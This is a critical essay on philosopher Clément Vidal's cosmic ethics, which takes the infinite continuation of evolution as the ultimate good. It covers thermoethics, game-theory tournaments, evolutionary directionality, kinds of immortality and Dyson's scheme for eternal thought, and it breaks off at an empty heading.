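# Clément Vidal on Cosmic Evolution, Ethics and Immortality

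## Vidal's question and his step from facts to values

Clément Vidal is a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who writes about the origin of the universe, its far future and the place of intelligent life in both. The last chapter of his doctoral thesis, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), is about ethics. In it he asks which values would hold at all times and places, for any intelligent beings. He answers that the ultimate good, the value for whose sake all others matter, is the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process.

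Vidal came to cosmology from other fields and says openly that he had no formal background in theoretical physics. CLEA's *Clément Vidal*, a short official biography, lists Paris degrees in philosophy (2002 and 2003), logic (2004) and cognitive science (2005). CLEA, the Center Leo Apostel, is an interdisciplinary research centre in Brussels. Vidal moved to the city in December 2005 to work under Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems and cybernetics (the theory of control and communication in machines and organisms). With the futurist John Smart, he also founded Evo Devo Universe, a research community that explores whether the universe both evolves and develops, somewhat as living things do.

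Springer published the thesis as a book, *The Beginning and the End*, in 2014, with a foreword by the historian of astronomy Steven J. Dick. Reviewers liked its broad scope. Springer's page for the book quotes Leemon McHenry in the library magazine *Choice*, who called it "an impressive work of up-to-date, scientifically informed philosophy", and Laurent Alexandre in *Le Monde*, who took its message to be that science exists, in the end, to fight the death of the universe. Andreas Losch (2015) reviewed it for the European Society for the Study of Science and Theology. The warmest endorsements come from Heylighen, one of Vidal's supervisors, and Smart, his co-founder, so they count for less. In the lines Springer quotes, neither McHenry nor Alexandre discusses the step from how the universe is to what anyone ought to do, on which Vidal's ethics depends.

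### A worldview that needs speculation

Vidal thinks the central aim of philosophy is to build a coherent and comprehensive worldview. He takes his list of questions from Apostel: What is there? Where does it all come from? Where are we going? What is good and what is evil? How should we act? Apostel added two more, about what is true and where to start. Vidal argues that everybody already has answers of some kind, because nobody can act without them, but that most people never spell theirs out.

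Answering such questions on a scale of billions of years takes guesswork, as Vidal acknowledges. He sorts speculations into three kinds. They are scientific if there are strong reasons to think that future observations will confirm or refute them, and philosophical if they extrapolate from scientific knowledge and philosophical principles to answer a fundamental philosophical problem. Anything that goes further is fictional. A speculation can move from one kind to another. Giordano Bruno's belief in other solar systems was philosophical in the sixteenth century, because nobody knew whether it could ever be checked. Better telescopes made it scientific, and it has been ordinary knowledge since astronomers reported the first planets around other stars in 1992. Bruno's belief that an "aether" fills space turned out to be wrong. In a comment to EE World, Vidal says that the alternative to careful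 speculation is to have nothing to say.

That is a fair defence of speculating about the far future, but it gives less support to Vidal's ethics. Bruno's planets could move from philosophy to science because astronomers could eventually observe them. Observation cannot show that the continuation of evolution is *good*, so Vidal's central claim about value has to rest on argument alone.

### Growing order and growing disorder

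The physics behind the question is thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. An engine can run on the temperature difference between a pot of boiling water and a cold room. Once the pot and the room are equally warm, all the energy is still there, but the engine stops. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. Entropy, loosely described as disorder, measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. For a system at a fixed temperature, F = U − TS, where F is free energy, U the total internal energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. If U stays the same and S goes up, F goes down.

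Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. The astronomer Arthur Eddington applied this to the universe in 1928 and concluded that it must end in heat death, a state with no free energy left. In Vidal's account of the stages, the Sun swells into a red giant in about five billion years and the Earth becomes too hot for life as we know it. Life could migrate to other stars, but those burn out too, and no new ones form once the hydrogen is gone. Even black holes are expected to evaporate.

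Vidal contrasts this with another trend. Over cosmic history, galaxies, stars, planets, cells, minds and technological societies have appeared, and the rise in complexity seems to be speeding up. He says it is unsettled which trend will prevail. He also quotes Darwin, who found it "an intolerable thought" that all sentient beings should be doomed to annihilation after such long progress.

Growing order is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics. Living cells and cities stay organised by using up free energy and giving off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings by more than they lower their own. Since growing complexity depends on free energy, its long record is no evidence that it can continue once the supply runs out. Vidal knows this, so he ultimately hopes that intelligent life will make new universes rather than save this one.

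John Messerly, a philosopher who praised Vidal's book, has a more modest worry about the same trend. In *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life* (2015), an essay that does not discuss Vidal by name, Messerly grants that consciousness and meaning have emerged during cosmic evolution, but says it doesn't follow that more of them will. Technology may bring utopia, dystopia or extinction, and he thinks this is reason enough to doubt that cosmic evolution by itself gives life meaning.

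### Survival of what, and for how long?

Vidal objects that human moral codes, religious or secular, draw on only a few thousand years of experience. He adapts five time scales from Dick: human (100 years), historical (10,000 years), evolutionary (10 million years), geological (5 billion years) and cosmological (13.7 billion years, the age of the universe, which cosmologists now put at 13.8 billion). Evolutionary ethics, which studies morality as a product of natural selection, already covers a period about a thousand times longer than ethics based on history. Vidal wants to extend the time scale by another factor of a thousand, to an ethics that would make sense before humanity and after it.

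Vidal starts from the claim that evolutionary ethics has already found the ultimate good, which is survival. He calls this "almost trivial" because it leaves open what should survive and for how long. The candidates range from oneself through family, culture and planet up to the universe, and the timescale could be a century or a geological age. Vidal answers "the evolutionary process" and "infinitely".

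Much of this comes from the Principia Cybernetica Project, a joint attempt to build a philosophy on cybernetics and evolution. Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin wrote in 1993 that one can derive the ultimate good as "the continuation of the process of evolution itself". On the negative side, this meant avoiding dead ends and general extinction; on the positive side, it meant constantly increasing fitness, intelligence, organisation and mastery over the universe. Vidal makes the continuation explicitly infinite. But each rung of his ladder is a finite multiple of the one below, and all of them measure the past, so 13.7 billion years of history cannot show that a value holds for an infinite future.

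His answer to "survival of what?" also has a problem. A process can continue while everyone who takes part in it dies, as evolution continued after the dinosaurs died out. Someone who cares about people, or about minds, needs a further reason to care about the process that produced them, and the 1993 formula supplies one only by including intelligence and mastery in its definition of the good. A planet of bacteria evolving forever would count as "continuation", but it would not satisfy Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin, or presumably Vidal.

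Vidal also moves from "is" to "ought" before he begins his argument about that step. He distinguishes descriptive ethics, which concerns what people do seek, from normative ethics, which concerns what they should seek, and he notes that evolutionary ethics is mostly descriptive. But then it can't have *concluded* that survival is the ultimate good. At most it has found that dispositions which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce tended to spread.

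### Does everyone cross the gap?

Vidal takes up that argument in a section titled "The Fallacious Naturalistic Fallacy". Two different objections go by the name "naturalistic fallacy". David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), observed that moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. G. E. Moore, who made the phrase famous in 1903, held that "good" does not mean the same as any natural property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved. Vidal distinguishes the two objections correctly and traces the is-ought problem back to Hume, but like many people, he still uses Moore's label for it.

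On Vidal's reading, Hume objects mainly to moving from "is" to "ought" *without justification*, which leaves room for a justified move. This is a minority view, though other scholars also read Hume less strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century interpretation is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, which R. M. Hare called "Hume's Law". Other scholars think Hume meant only that people can't first discover virtue and vice by reason alone. On this reading, they also need feelings of approval and disapproval, and can then draw moral conclusions from facts about how character affects others.

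This gentler interpretation of Hume does not help Vidal much, though. On this interpretation, people can move from facts to values only through human sentiment. Vidal has given up that route by deliberately setting aside introspection, common sense and other subjective sources, because he sees no way of extending them to a cosmic scale.

Vidal bases his case on two examples. In 1851 Herbert Spencer attacked laws that protected the poor. He wrote that under the "natural order of things" society constantly excretes its unhealthy and slow members, and that people who interfere only multiply the incompetent. Vidal calls this a "bad naturalistic fallacy", and adds a passage from Hitler in praise of killing sick children to show where such reasoning can lead. His "good" one goes from "humans need biodiversity" to "we should promote biodiversity", which few people would object to. Vidal says the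 two inferences have the same form, so the form can't be what is wrong with Spencer's. He concludes that we should ask how to commit the fallacy, since "we are going to commit it anyway".

Written out in full, the examples look different:

- Humans need biodiversity. *We should protect what humans need.* So we should promote biodiversity.
- Nature weeds out the weak. *We should let society do what nature does.* So we should not help the poor.

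Both arguments are now valid, and neither derives an "ought" from an "is", because each has a middle premise that already contains an "ought". Most readers accept the biodiversity argument and reject Spencer's because, on moral grounds, they accept the middle premise of the first and reject that of the second. Vidal might reply that "need" is already a value-laden word, so the biodiversity argument was complete without the added premise. But it matters whose need it is, since a tumour needs a blood supply and nobody concludes that doctors should provide one.

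Vidal is right that any usable ethics must combine facts with values. Without ecology, nobody would know that biodiversity matters to human welfare. But Hume never denied that, and it is a much weaker claim than saying that everyone commits the fallacy. The same gap appears in the "is-ought test" that Vidal proposes early in the thesis and appeals to again here, which asks whether a person's description of the world is consistent with that person's values. The question is sensible, and he applies it well to determinism, since someone who thinks that everything is determined must explain how humans can be free. But consistency rules out very little. For example, hoping that life will fade away quietly with the stars is entirely consistent with modern cosmology.

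On a strict reading, Hume's point is that claims about what ought to be don't follow from claims about what is. Better science would not close this gap, because it adds only more and better claims about what is. *Evolution to Autonomy*, an essay in the journal *Cosmos and History*, suggests instead that Hume's scepticism has only as much authority as the Newtonian picture of nature behind it, which relativity, quantum theory and the science of complex systems have since overturned. This idea is appealing for someone with Vidal's interests, but it doesn't answer the strict reading.

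### Why exempt survival?

A harder problem is internal to Vidal's argument. He considers it a major insight of evolutionary ethics that our existing beliefs, motivations and values have no special or universal validity, because they were selected to meet past evolutionary needs. He uses this to set aside merely human morality in favor of a cosmic one. But if selection produced any of our values, it produced the wish to survive, and it is unclear why that wish should be exempt.

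Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argues in *Evolution and ethics* (1998) that one cannot consistently claim both that evolution unmasks ethics and that it justifies particular ethical norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, which William FitzPatrick revised in July 2025, sets out the best-known version of the unmasking argument, from Sharon Street. Street argues that natural selection has thoroughly shaped our evaluative judgments. It favoured dispositions that helped our ancestors leave more offspring, whether or not the resulting judgments were true. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, our judgments would match them only by coincidence, which we have no right to assume.

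David Enoch has offered a solution that comes close to what Vidal needs. If survival is good, then selection, by giving us beliefs that promote survival, would also have given us beliefs that are roughly true. In reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, one can ask how anyone knows that survival is good if that belief also came from selection, the process whose reliability is in doubt. David Copp's proposal faces a similar objection. Copp holds that moral truths depend on the codes that let societies meet their basic needs, including the need to continue existing, so selection would tend to lead people towards the truth. Street answers that such a theory appeals to us because we have evolved minds.

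Vidal gives his own reason for putting survival first, writing that fitness is "tautologically a good value, because it implies survival". But the tautology is only that fit things tend to last, which is a separate claim from saying that lasting is good. A better argument would be that whatever anyone values, somebody has to be around to pursue it. This is mostly true and important, and it would apply to extraterrestrials as much as to us. But it makes survival a nearly universal *means*, and Vidal wants an ultimate end.

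Vidal's remaining defence is that he takes "inspirations" from science and does not pretend to deduce absolute moral theorems from it. Scientific models change, so an ethics that draws on them can't be certain either. He revised the chapter to stress this point after his thesis defence in June 2013. The disclaimer weakens Street's argument, which is aimed at people who believe in moral truths independent of our attitudes. If Vidal is only recommending a value that evolved creatures may adopt on reflection, there is no coincidence to explain. But he also defines ultimate values as valid at all times and everywhere in the universe, and a recommendation is not valid in that way. Intelligent beings elsewhere could understand all the physics and not mind their line coming to an end, without making any mistake that he could point to.

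## Values drawn from energy, evolution and development

Vidal draws values from three areas of science. Thermodynamics gives him a rule about energy that would apply to any living thing anywhere. Evolutionary theory gives him survival strategies, which are more practical but can serve any purpose. He looks for a purpose in development, the idea that persons, societies and perhaps the universe grow in a particular direction.

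### Using energy well

In 1912, the Nobel-winning chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a "thermodynamic imperative", which tells people not to waste free energy but to treasure it and use it as well as they can. Vidal makes this the core of thermoethics, an ethics that judges actions by how well they use free energy and avoid needless entropy. On this view, killing is wrong because it destroys an organisation of trillions of cells, and burning a library is wrong because it destroys a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. Vidal likes the rule because it does not depend on what living things are made of, so it would also apply to posthumans and extraterrestrials.

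Robert Freitas coined the word in *Xenology* (1979), a book about extraterrestrial life, while looking for rules to govern first contact between intelligent species. His basic principle is that all living beings should act "so as to minimize the total entropy of the universe", or to maximise negentropy, meaning order. He derives three duties from this principle, in order of priority: do not destroy, preserve what exists, and create more.

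Taken literally, the principle gives strange results. Total entropy rises whatever anyone does, and living bodies speed it up. An adult of 65 kilograms turns food into heat at about 130 watts, according to figures in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2015). Killing that person stops the flow, so someone who only wanted to minimise entropy would have no reason to object. A library of irreplaceable manuscripts gives off about as much heat when it burns as the same weight of blank paper. The harm in Vidal's examples is the loss of organisation and knowledge, which thermodynamic entropy barely measures. He distinguishes thermodynamic entropy from informational entropy and sets informational entropy aside because he finds the concept of information too unclear, but his own examples depend on it.

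Freitas adds a corollary about rights, which Vidal quotes without objecting. Beings of equal negentropy have equal rights and responsibilities, and more negentropic beings have more of both. From this Freitas derives a "Rule of Submission", under which every race should willingly submit to what a more ordered race does to it, provided the information gained outweighs the entropy suffered. People, for example, may exploit a forest, but only as trustees who preserve it except where exploiting it adds to the total order. Freitas thinks conscious visitors would have had the right to convert the Earth to their own use ten million years ago, but that this right lapsed once human consciousness appeared. He also expects orders of mind above consciousness, which would stand in the same relation to us as we do to trees. Their trusteeship would give us little protection, because the higher being also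 decides how much exploitation the cosmos needs.

### Sunlight and forests

Vidal's main example of waste comes from David Criswell, who in 1985 compared the 20 kilowatts used by each person in the industrial nations with the sunlight escaping into space. The escaping sunlight came to 81 million gigawatts for each person on Earth, about 4 trillion times as much. The gap is even wider for the average person worldwide, who used about 2,300 watts in 2015 according to Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021). Vidal concludes that it is thermoethical to go to the stars and use their energy for intelligent work.

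The number measures how much sunlight there is, but letting that sunlight go is a waste only if there is something worth doing with it. Sunlight crossing empty space produces hardly any entropy until something absorbs it. A civilisation that caught it, used it and gave off the same energy as heat at room temperature would multiply the sunlight's original entropy roughly twentyfold. Ostwald's advice to make the best use of energy and Freitas's advice to minimise entropy, which Vidal calls similar, therefore conflict in his own leading example.

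They differ again over a finding that Vidal cites later as evidence that evolution has a direction. Eric Schneider and James Kay argue in *Life and the Second Law* that ordered structures run down differences in energy faster than disordered processes do. In a toy made of two plastic bottles joined neck to neck, water takes about six minutes to drain from the top bottle, but only about eleven seconds if a slight spin forms a vortex. Schneider and Kay think ecosystems degrade solar energy in much the same way. Thermal scans from aircraft over an Oregon forest showed that a quarry degraded 62% of the net solar radiation it received, a clear-cut 65% and a 400-year-old stand of Douglas fir 90%. The old forest was also 26°C cooler than the quarry.

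Later work on forests supports this. According to *Solar Energy Transformation Strategies by Ecosystems of the Boreal Zone*, entropy production rises as a forest matures and falls as the community breaks down. *A Photon Force and Flow for Dissipative Structuring* puts the entropy production of an old spruce forest close to the maximum possible for a perfectly black surface, and attributes this to a "thermodynamic imperative". This is nearly the reverse of Ostwald's imperative. If the aim were to produce as little entropy as possible, the quarry would rank above the forest.

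Researchers still disagree about whether nature *in general* favours faster entropy production. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, put a voltage across two suspensions of silver particles wired in parallel. Usually only one of them formed a conducting path, which lowered the voltage available to the other. The experiment supports a law of maximum entropy production, but Han and colleagues say that such principles are not widely accepted, partly because their proponents often don't specify which entropy they mean: the system's, the energy source's, or the total. Chaisson sees neither a maximum nor a minimum entropy principle in data on systems ranging from galaxies to machines.

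Ostwald's version can survive this objection if one separates flows of energy from stocks. Sunlight falling on Oregon will turn into heat anyway, and a forest supports far more life with it than a quarry does. Coal and unburnt hydrogen would last if left alone, so using them up faster than necessary is a waste in the ordinary sense. Vidal doesn't make this distinction. He praises hypothetical stellivores (civilisations that feed on stars) as "very thermoethical" if they exhaust all the matter around a black hole. Someone who wants evolution to go on for ever ought to care about how fast they exhaust it as well.

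Vidal himself raises another objection, that disorder can be creative. A bloody revolution may lead to a fairer society, and the catastrophe that ended the age of dinosaurs made room for mammals. He replies that thermoethics still holds if such crises bring better organisation or better use of energy in the long run. But he admits that people in the middle of a crisis can hardly know whether it will bring such improvements or only destruction. This is a serious weakness in a guide to action, since anyone who wants to start mass violence can promise a better order afterwards. Vidal concludes that thermoethics is hard to translate into concrete principles because it is universal, so he turns to evolution.

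### Six trade-offs

Vidal describes six trade-offs that living things must manage: egoism against altruism, stability against adaptability, specialist against generalist, exploration against exploitation, competition against cooperation, and the "r–K" trade-off between having many offspring quickly and having a few that live long.

Stability is a system's internal fitness, which Vidal connects in humans with health, strength and autonomy. A system becomes more stable by tightening the bonds between its parts. Adaptability is the capacity to cope with outside disturbances and to use new resources, and its related human values include wealth, diversity and innovation. A system that only reinforces what it already has will lose to rivals that find better ways of getting resources. Evolution balances the two by variation and selection, much as people learn by trial and error. The right amount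 of stability depends on how far ahead one looks and on what one wants to preserve, such as a body, a company or a planet.

Vidal relies on game theory for his treatment of competition and cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Over many rounds, players can reward and punish each other. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated game. Tit-for-tat, a very short program, won both of his tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

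Vidal compares tit-for-tat with familiar moral rules. Someone who always follows the Golden Rule invites exploitation, and "an eye for an eye" can keep a feud going forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates first, retaliates at once and then forgives. Vidal stresses that the competitors were "cold-blooded" game theorists with no ethical presuppositions, so cooperation won because it was effective.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving 1980s code and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, so Axelrod's result was not due to chance. But the field suited it, since many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and wrote programs to resemble it or work well with it, and the programs cooperated about 75% of the time. That undercuts Vidal's picture of a contest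 with no bias towards cooperation. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being flipped, tit-for-tat lost its lead. In a field of 272 programs it did not make the top sixteen, and the winners cooperated with one another while exploiting weaker opponents.

Accidents hurt tit-for-tat because one mistaken defection can set off a long cycle of retaliation. Vidal acknowledges this and mentions a more generous version that overlooks a third of defections. A larger problem for him is how much the success of cooperation depends on the players meeting again. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 195 strategies through 45,686 tournaments. Where matches were likely to end soon, strategies that mostly defected did best. They also describe a 2004 tournament in which a team from Southampton entered 60 programs that could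 recognise one another and colluded to raise the scores of a few, which took the top three places. Vidal gives an everyday example of collusion, phone companies that cooperate to keep prices high. He concludes that anyone recommending cooperation must also say *who* should cooperate with whom.

### Why these are means

Vidal takes the idea of a balance from Aristotle, for whom each virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. He thinks the middle is not always best, because some situations call for complete altruism or for nothing but exploration. So he proposes "metadaptation", adjusting every trade-off to the circumstances. This is closer to Aristotle than Vidal suggests, since Aristotle's mean depends on the person and the occasion rather than being a fixed midpoint. The important difference is that Aristotle could explain the purpose of courage through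 his account of a good human life.

Vidal acknowledges that his trade-offs lack such an account. They help with adapting to any circumstances for any purpose, good or bad. A gang, for example, has to balance exploration and exploitation as much as a hospital does. He therefore calls them a theory of action rather than a theory of values. People can also choose to go against survival and reproduction, and he suggests that such choices may be ethical if they contribute to social progress, which requires a definition of progress.

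### Is evolution going anywhere?

The most complex organisms today are almost certainly more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but the reason is disputed. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that chance is enough to explain the increase. *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, which criticises the idea, compares life to a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall, which represents the minimum complexity life can have. Life began near that minimum, and the drunkard will sooner or later wander away from the wall because he cannot pass through it. Gould granted that the most complex species, and even the average one, may have become more complex over time, according to Beliefnet's *the accidental creationist* (2002), an essay by another of his critics. He denied that this random drift was progress.

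Vidal replies with three arguments. The broadest comes from Richard Dawkins, who reviewed Gould's book in *Human chauvinism* (1997). Dawkins defines progress as "a tendency for lineages to improve cumulatively their adaptive fit" to their own way of life. Natural selection keeps small gains, so this kind of progress does happen, but separately in every lineage. Vidal's example of a specialist is a moth whose very long tongue reaches into a single kind of orchid in Madagascar. By Dawkins's definition, a longer tongue is progress, and so is a better hook on a tapeworm. The definition therefore doesn't establish the common direction that Vidal needs.

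John Stewart argues that cooperative groups eventually outcompete the rest, so evolution either moves towards wider cooperation or stops. This gives evolution a direction, but the argument depends on the conditions for cooperation that the tournaments brought out. Francis Heylighen argues that a system able to survive situations A, B and C is fitter than one that can survive only A and B, all else being equal, so abilities should accumulate. But all else is often not equal, because abilities take energy to maintain. Fish that colonise dark caves, for example, tend to lose their eyes. Heylighen also points out that his ranking is only partial. It doesn't determine whether surviving A, B and C is better than surviving C, D and E, which leaves evolution unpredictable.

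Researchers can use simulations to study the role of selection. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes runs that switch natural selection on or off for artificial creatures while keeping the other population and genetic statistics constant. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, concludes that an arrow of complexity exists and is best understood as a passive trend, which fits Gould's view better than Vidal's.

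### Energy per kilogram

Vidal's most quantitative evidence for a direction comes from Chaisson, who measures complexity by energy rate density, the power flowing through each kilogram of a system. The approximate values are:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Leaf during photosynthesis | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 20 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Machines | 10 to 3,000 |

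Systems that appeared later in cosmic history generally score higher. A human body scores ten thousand times higher than the Sun, and jet aircraft score higher than brains. The figure for society is 50 watts per kilogram. Dividing the 19 terawatts that humanity uses by this figure gives 380 billion kilograms, roughly the weight of the world's people. The calculation therefore leaves out the buildings and machines through which most of the energy flows, and including them would make the figure much lower.

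The measure also fits badly with Ostwald's imperative. If two engines weigh the same and do the same work, the one that burns more fuel has the higher energy rate density. Chaisson allows for an optimal range, since too much energy destroys a system. He is also more cautious than Vidal about what the trend means, writing that his arrow of time implies no directionality apart from growing disorder and that he finds no purpose or plan in the data. Vidal later criticised measures of this kind.

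### Stages of growth

In psychology, Vidal starts from Robert Kegan's account of how people's sense of self changes as they mature. At each stage, a person can reflect on and control what they *were* at the stage before. A baby is its reflexes. A slightly older child has reflexes and is its impulses, and later it has impulses and is its needs. The person then steps back from needs, then relationships, then ideology.

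Kegan's sequence ends at a stage that Vidal labels 5–6, and Vidal adds three more. At the evolutionary stage (7), people identify with all evolving systems and become detached from the human species, which they see as one among many. At the cosmological stage (8), they identify with the universe and worry about its end. At the infinite stage (9), they see even the universe as an object, something temporary that they have rather than are. They care about an endless succession of universes, each producing intelligence that makes the next. In this scheme, the most developed minds would want what Vidal considers the ultimate good, the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process.

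Vidal says that no psychological research supports these three stages. They also can't support his ultimate good, because he wrote it into stage 9 himself. Kegan's pattern of stepping back from what one used to be doesn't determine what one should identify with next. Someone who outgrew loyalty to nation and species might come to care about every creature that can suffer, but not care whether universes reproduce.

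For societies, Vidal has data. He cites Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found in the World Values Survey that countries tend to move from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. He also cites Steven Pinker's case that violence has declined over timescales from years to millennia. Both findings describe the past. Neither trend is bound to continue, and Pinker never said that the decline in violence was. Anyone who bases an ethics on such trends has to explain what happens to its values if the trends reverse.

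### Following a trend

Even if all these trends were real and lasting, Vidal would still need a reason to follow them, which is again the step from "is" to "ought". He sees the danger and discusses the Nazis' use of evolutionary progress. He answers that their biology was out of date, since biologists now value diversity within a species and know that culture changes much faster than genes. All this is true, but better biology would not have made the murders any less wrong. *Better than bacteria*, the Independent's review of Gould, separates two faults of the crude evolutionists of the past, who got their science wrong and also confused biological progress with moral advance.

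A trend can still be useful to know about, because it shows what is feasible and what will be hard to resist. If larger cooperative groups do tend to win, people who want peace have some reason for hope. But the trend only helps them plan for a peace they already wanted.

Vidal does not follow every trend. He wants intelligent life to fight the rise of entropy towards heat death, which is the best-established trend in cosmology. Like most people, he sides with growing complexity against growing disorder. But both are trends, so the reason for joining one and fighting the other can't be that it is a trend.

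## Five kinds of immortality and the survival of intelligence

Vidal distinguishes five kinds of immortality. The first two are personal, and the other three are transpersonal, meaning that what survives is something beyond the self with which a person identifies. He thinks that people who come to identify with the universe will resist its heat death much as they now resist their own deaths.

| Kind | What survives | For how long | Why Vidal moves on |
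|---|---|---|---|
| Spiritual | The soul | Forever | There is no evidence of an afterlife |
| Individual | The person, in a living body or a computer | While free energy lasts | It holds evolution back, and free energy runs out |
| Creative | Works, discoveries and ideas | Centuries or millennia | People eventually forget them |
| Evolutionary | Genes, life on Earth, the noosphere | Up to a few billion years | The Sun dies |
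| Cosmological | Cosmic evolution, from one universe to the next | Infinitely | He doesn't: this is his ultimate good |

The noosphere is the planet-wide network of human and machine thought, which Vidal usually calls the global brain. He suggests that people want the later kinds of immortality as they mature, and links these kinds to the speculative stages he added to Kegan's. He offers this as a hypothesis for psychologists to test.

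### Cave's four narratives

Vidal draws on the philosopher Stephen Cave, whose book *Immortality* (2012) sorts the hopes of past civilisations into four narratives: staying alive, resurrection, the soul and legacy. Vidal doesn't always use these categories as Cave does. He puts Buddhist rebirth under resurrection, but Cave uses that term for a dead body rising again and discusses reincarnation under the soul. Vidal also treats freezing the dead and copying minds into computers as ways of staying alive, while Cave counts both as modern forms of resurrection. Cave's label shows more clearly the risk that the original person is gone and whoever wakes up is only a copy.

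Vidal's own doubts about digital survival are more practical. He compares a brain pattern without its body to a twenty-year-old hard drive without a compatible motherboard, and thinks someone revived after 200 years would be badly adapted to the new world.

All three of Vidal's transpersonal kinds are legacies in Cave's sense. Vidal says Cave recommends hoping for a legacy while learning to accept death. But Cave argues that all four narratives fail, because someone who leaves books or children behind is still dead. Vidal answers that the self can grow. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who compared a good life to a river that widens until it merges with the sea. This may well make death easier to face, but people don't survive death by identifying with something that outlasts them.

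### Should anyone live for ever?

Vidal gives arguments for and against individual immortality. One argument against it is that evolution needs variation, so a species whose members never died would stop adapting and eventually be outcompeted. Another compares society to a body, in which 50 to 70 billion cells die every day. A cell that fails to die can become a cancer, and Vidal wonders whether life-extension researchers are growing a "societal cancer".

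The cancer analogy is weak. Tumours do harm because their cells multiply and spread, whereas most neurons in a healthy brain last a lifetime. Cells also exist to serve the body, and few people think that citizens exist to serve society. The argument from variation is better, but Vidal himself stresses that culture now changes much faster than genes. A society of very old people would need new ideas and some way of removing those in power, but neither requires anybody to die.

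On the other side, Vidal says that death was acceptable when the important information was in the genes, which parents pass on. Most of what people learn today is cultural, and much of it is lost when they die. He also thinks that people who expected to live for billions of years would have to care about climate change and the death of the Sun, so individual immortality might be a necessary step towards a longer-sighted ethics. That is possible, but many people don't prepare for their own future even over much shorter periods, such as the thirty years before they retire. Vidal ultimately prefers people who care about the far future without expecting to see it.

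### Thinking for ever on limited energy

Vidal later applied the same four narratives to the whole universe in *Cosmological Immortality* (2014). Staying alive on that scale means making a limited supply of free energy last for ever, and in 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out a way to do it. The physicists Krauss and Starkman set out his scheme in detail in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* before arguing against it.

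Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so it could move into something that runs colder. At temperature T, its speed of thought would fall in proportion to T, but its power use would fall in proportion to T². Halving the temperature would therefore halve the energy each thought uses. But the most heat a body can radiate falls as T³, so below a certain temperature the mind would produce waste heat faster than it could radiate it.

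Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, cooling off while it sleeps. Suppose the temperature falls over time as t⁻ᵖ, and the fraction of time spent awake falls in proportion to the temperature. Total experience then grows as ∫t⁻²ᵖdt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2. Total energy use is proportional to ∫t⁻³ᵖdt, which is finite if p is more than 1/3. Any p between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore gives infinite experience for finite energy, a requirement that *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* calls "Dyson's condition". With p = 0.4, for example, each time the universe became 32 times older, the civilisation would double its total experience and halve the energy it still needed. The scheme uses neither black holes nor relativity, although Vidal describes it as hibernating near black holes with the help of relativity.

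Krauss and Starkman give several reasons why the scheme fails. The simplest is that a sleeping civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. Another is dark energy, the unexplained property of space that makes its expansion speed up. If the density of dark energy is constant, space never gets colder than about 10⁻²⁹ kelvin, and a mind can cool below that only by using energy for refrigeration.

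Reversible computing could avoid most of the energy that computing needs. Vidal credits Rolf Landauer with proving that logic gates can run without using energy, but Landauer's 1961 argument was that *erasing* a bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid using this energy by never erasing anything. But a civilisation that can only gather a finite amount of matter has a finite memory, and once the memory is full it must either erase something or stop learning. It could go on shuffling the same data for ever, but Krauss and Starkman don't think it makes sense to call that life.

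According to *Scientific Eschatology*, Dyson turned to analog memory, proposing to store information in the angles between objects such as stars, since an expanding universe offers ever more room for it. Constant dark energy would prevent this too. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in a little over two trillion years, nothing outside our local supercluster of galaxies will be detectable. Gravity will hold the remaining stars together, so the space between them won't keep growing.

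In *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything*, a long critique that Vidal invited, the philosopher of science Vaas (2009) quantifies the limit. With constant dark energy, a civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules and process about 10¹²⁰ bits. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would reach that limit in 600 years. A civilisation that used less could last much longer. Krauss and Starkman estimate that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle survive for more than 10⁵⁰ years, but Vidal wants infinite survival.

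### If dark energy fades

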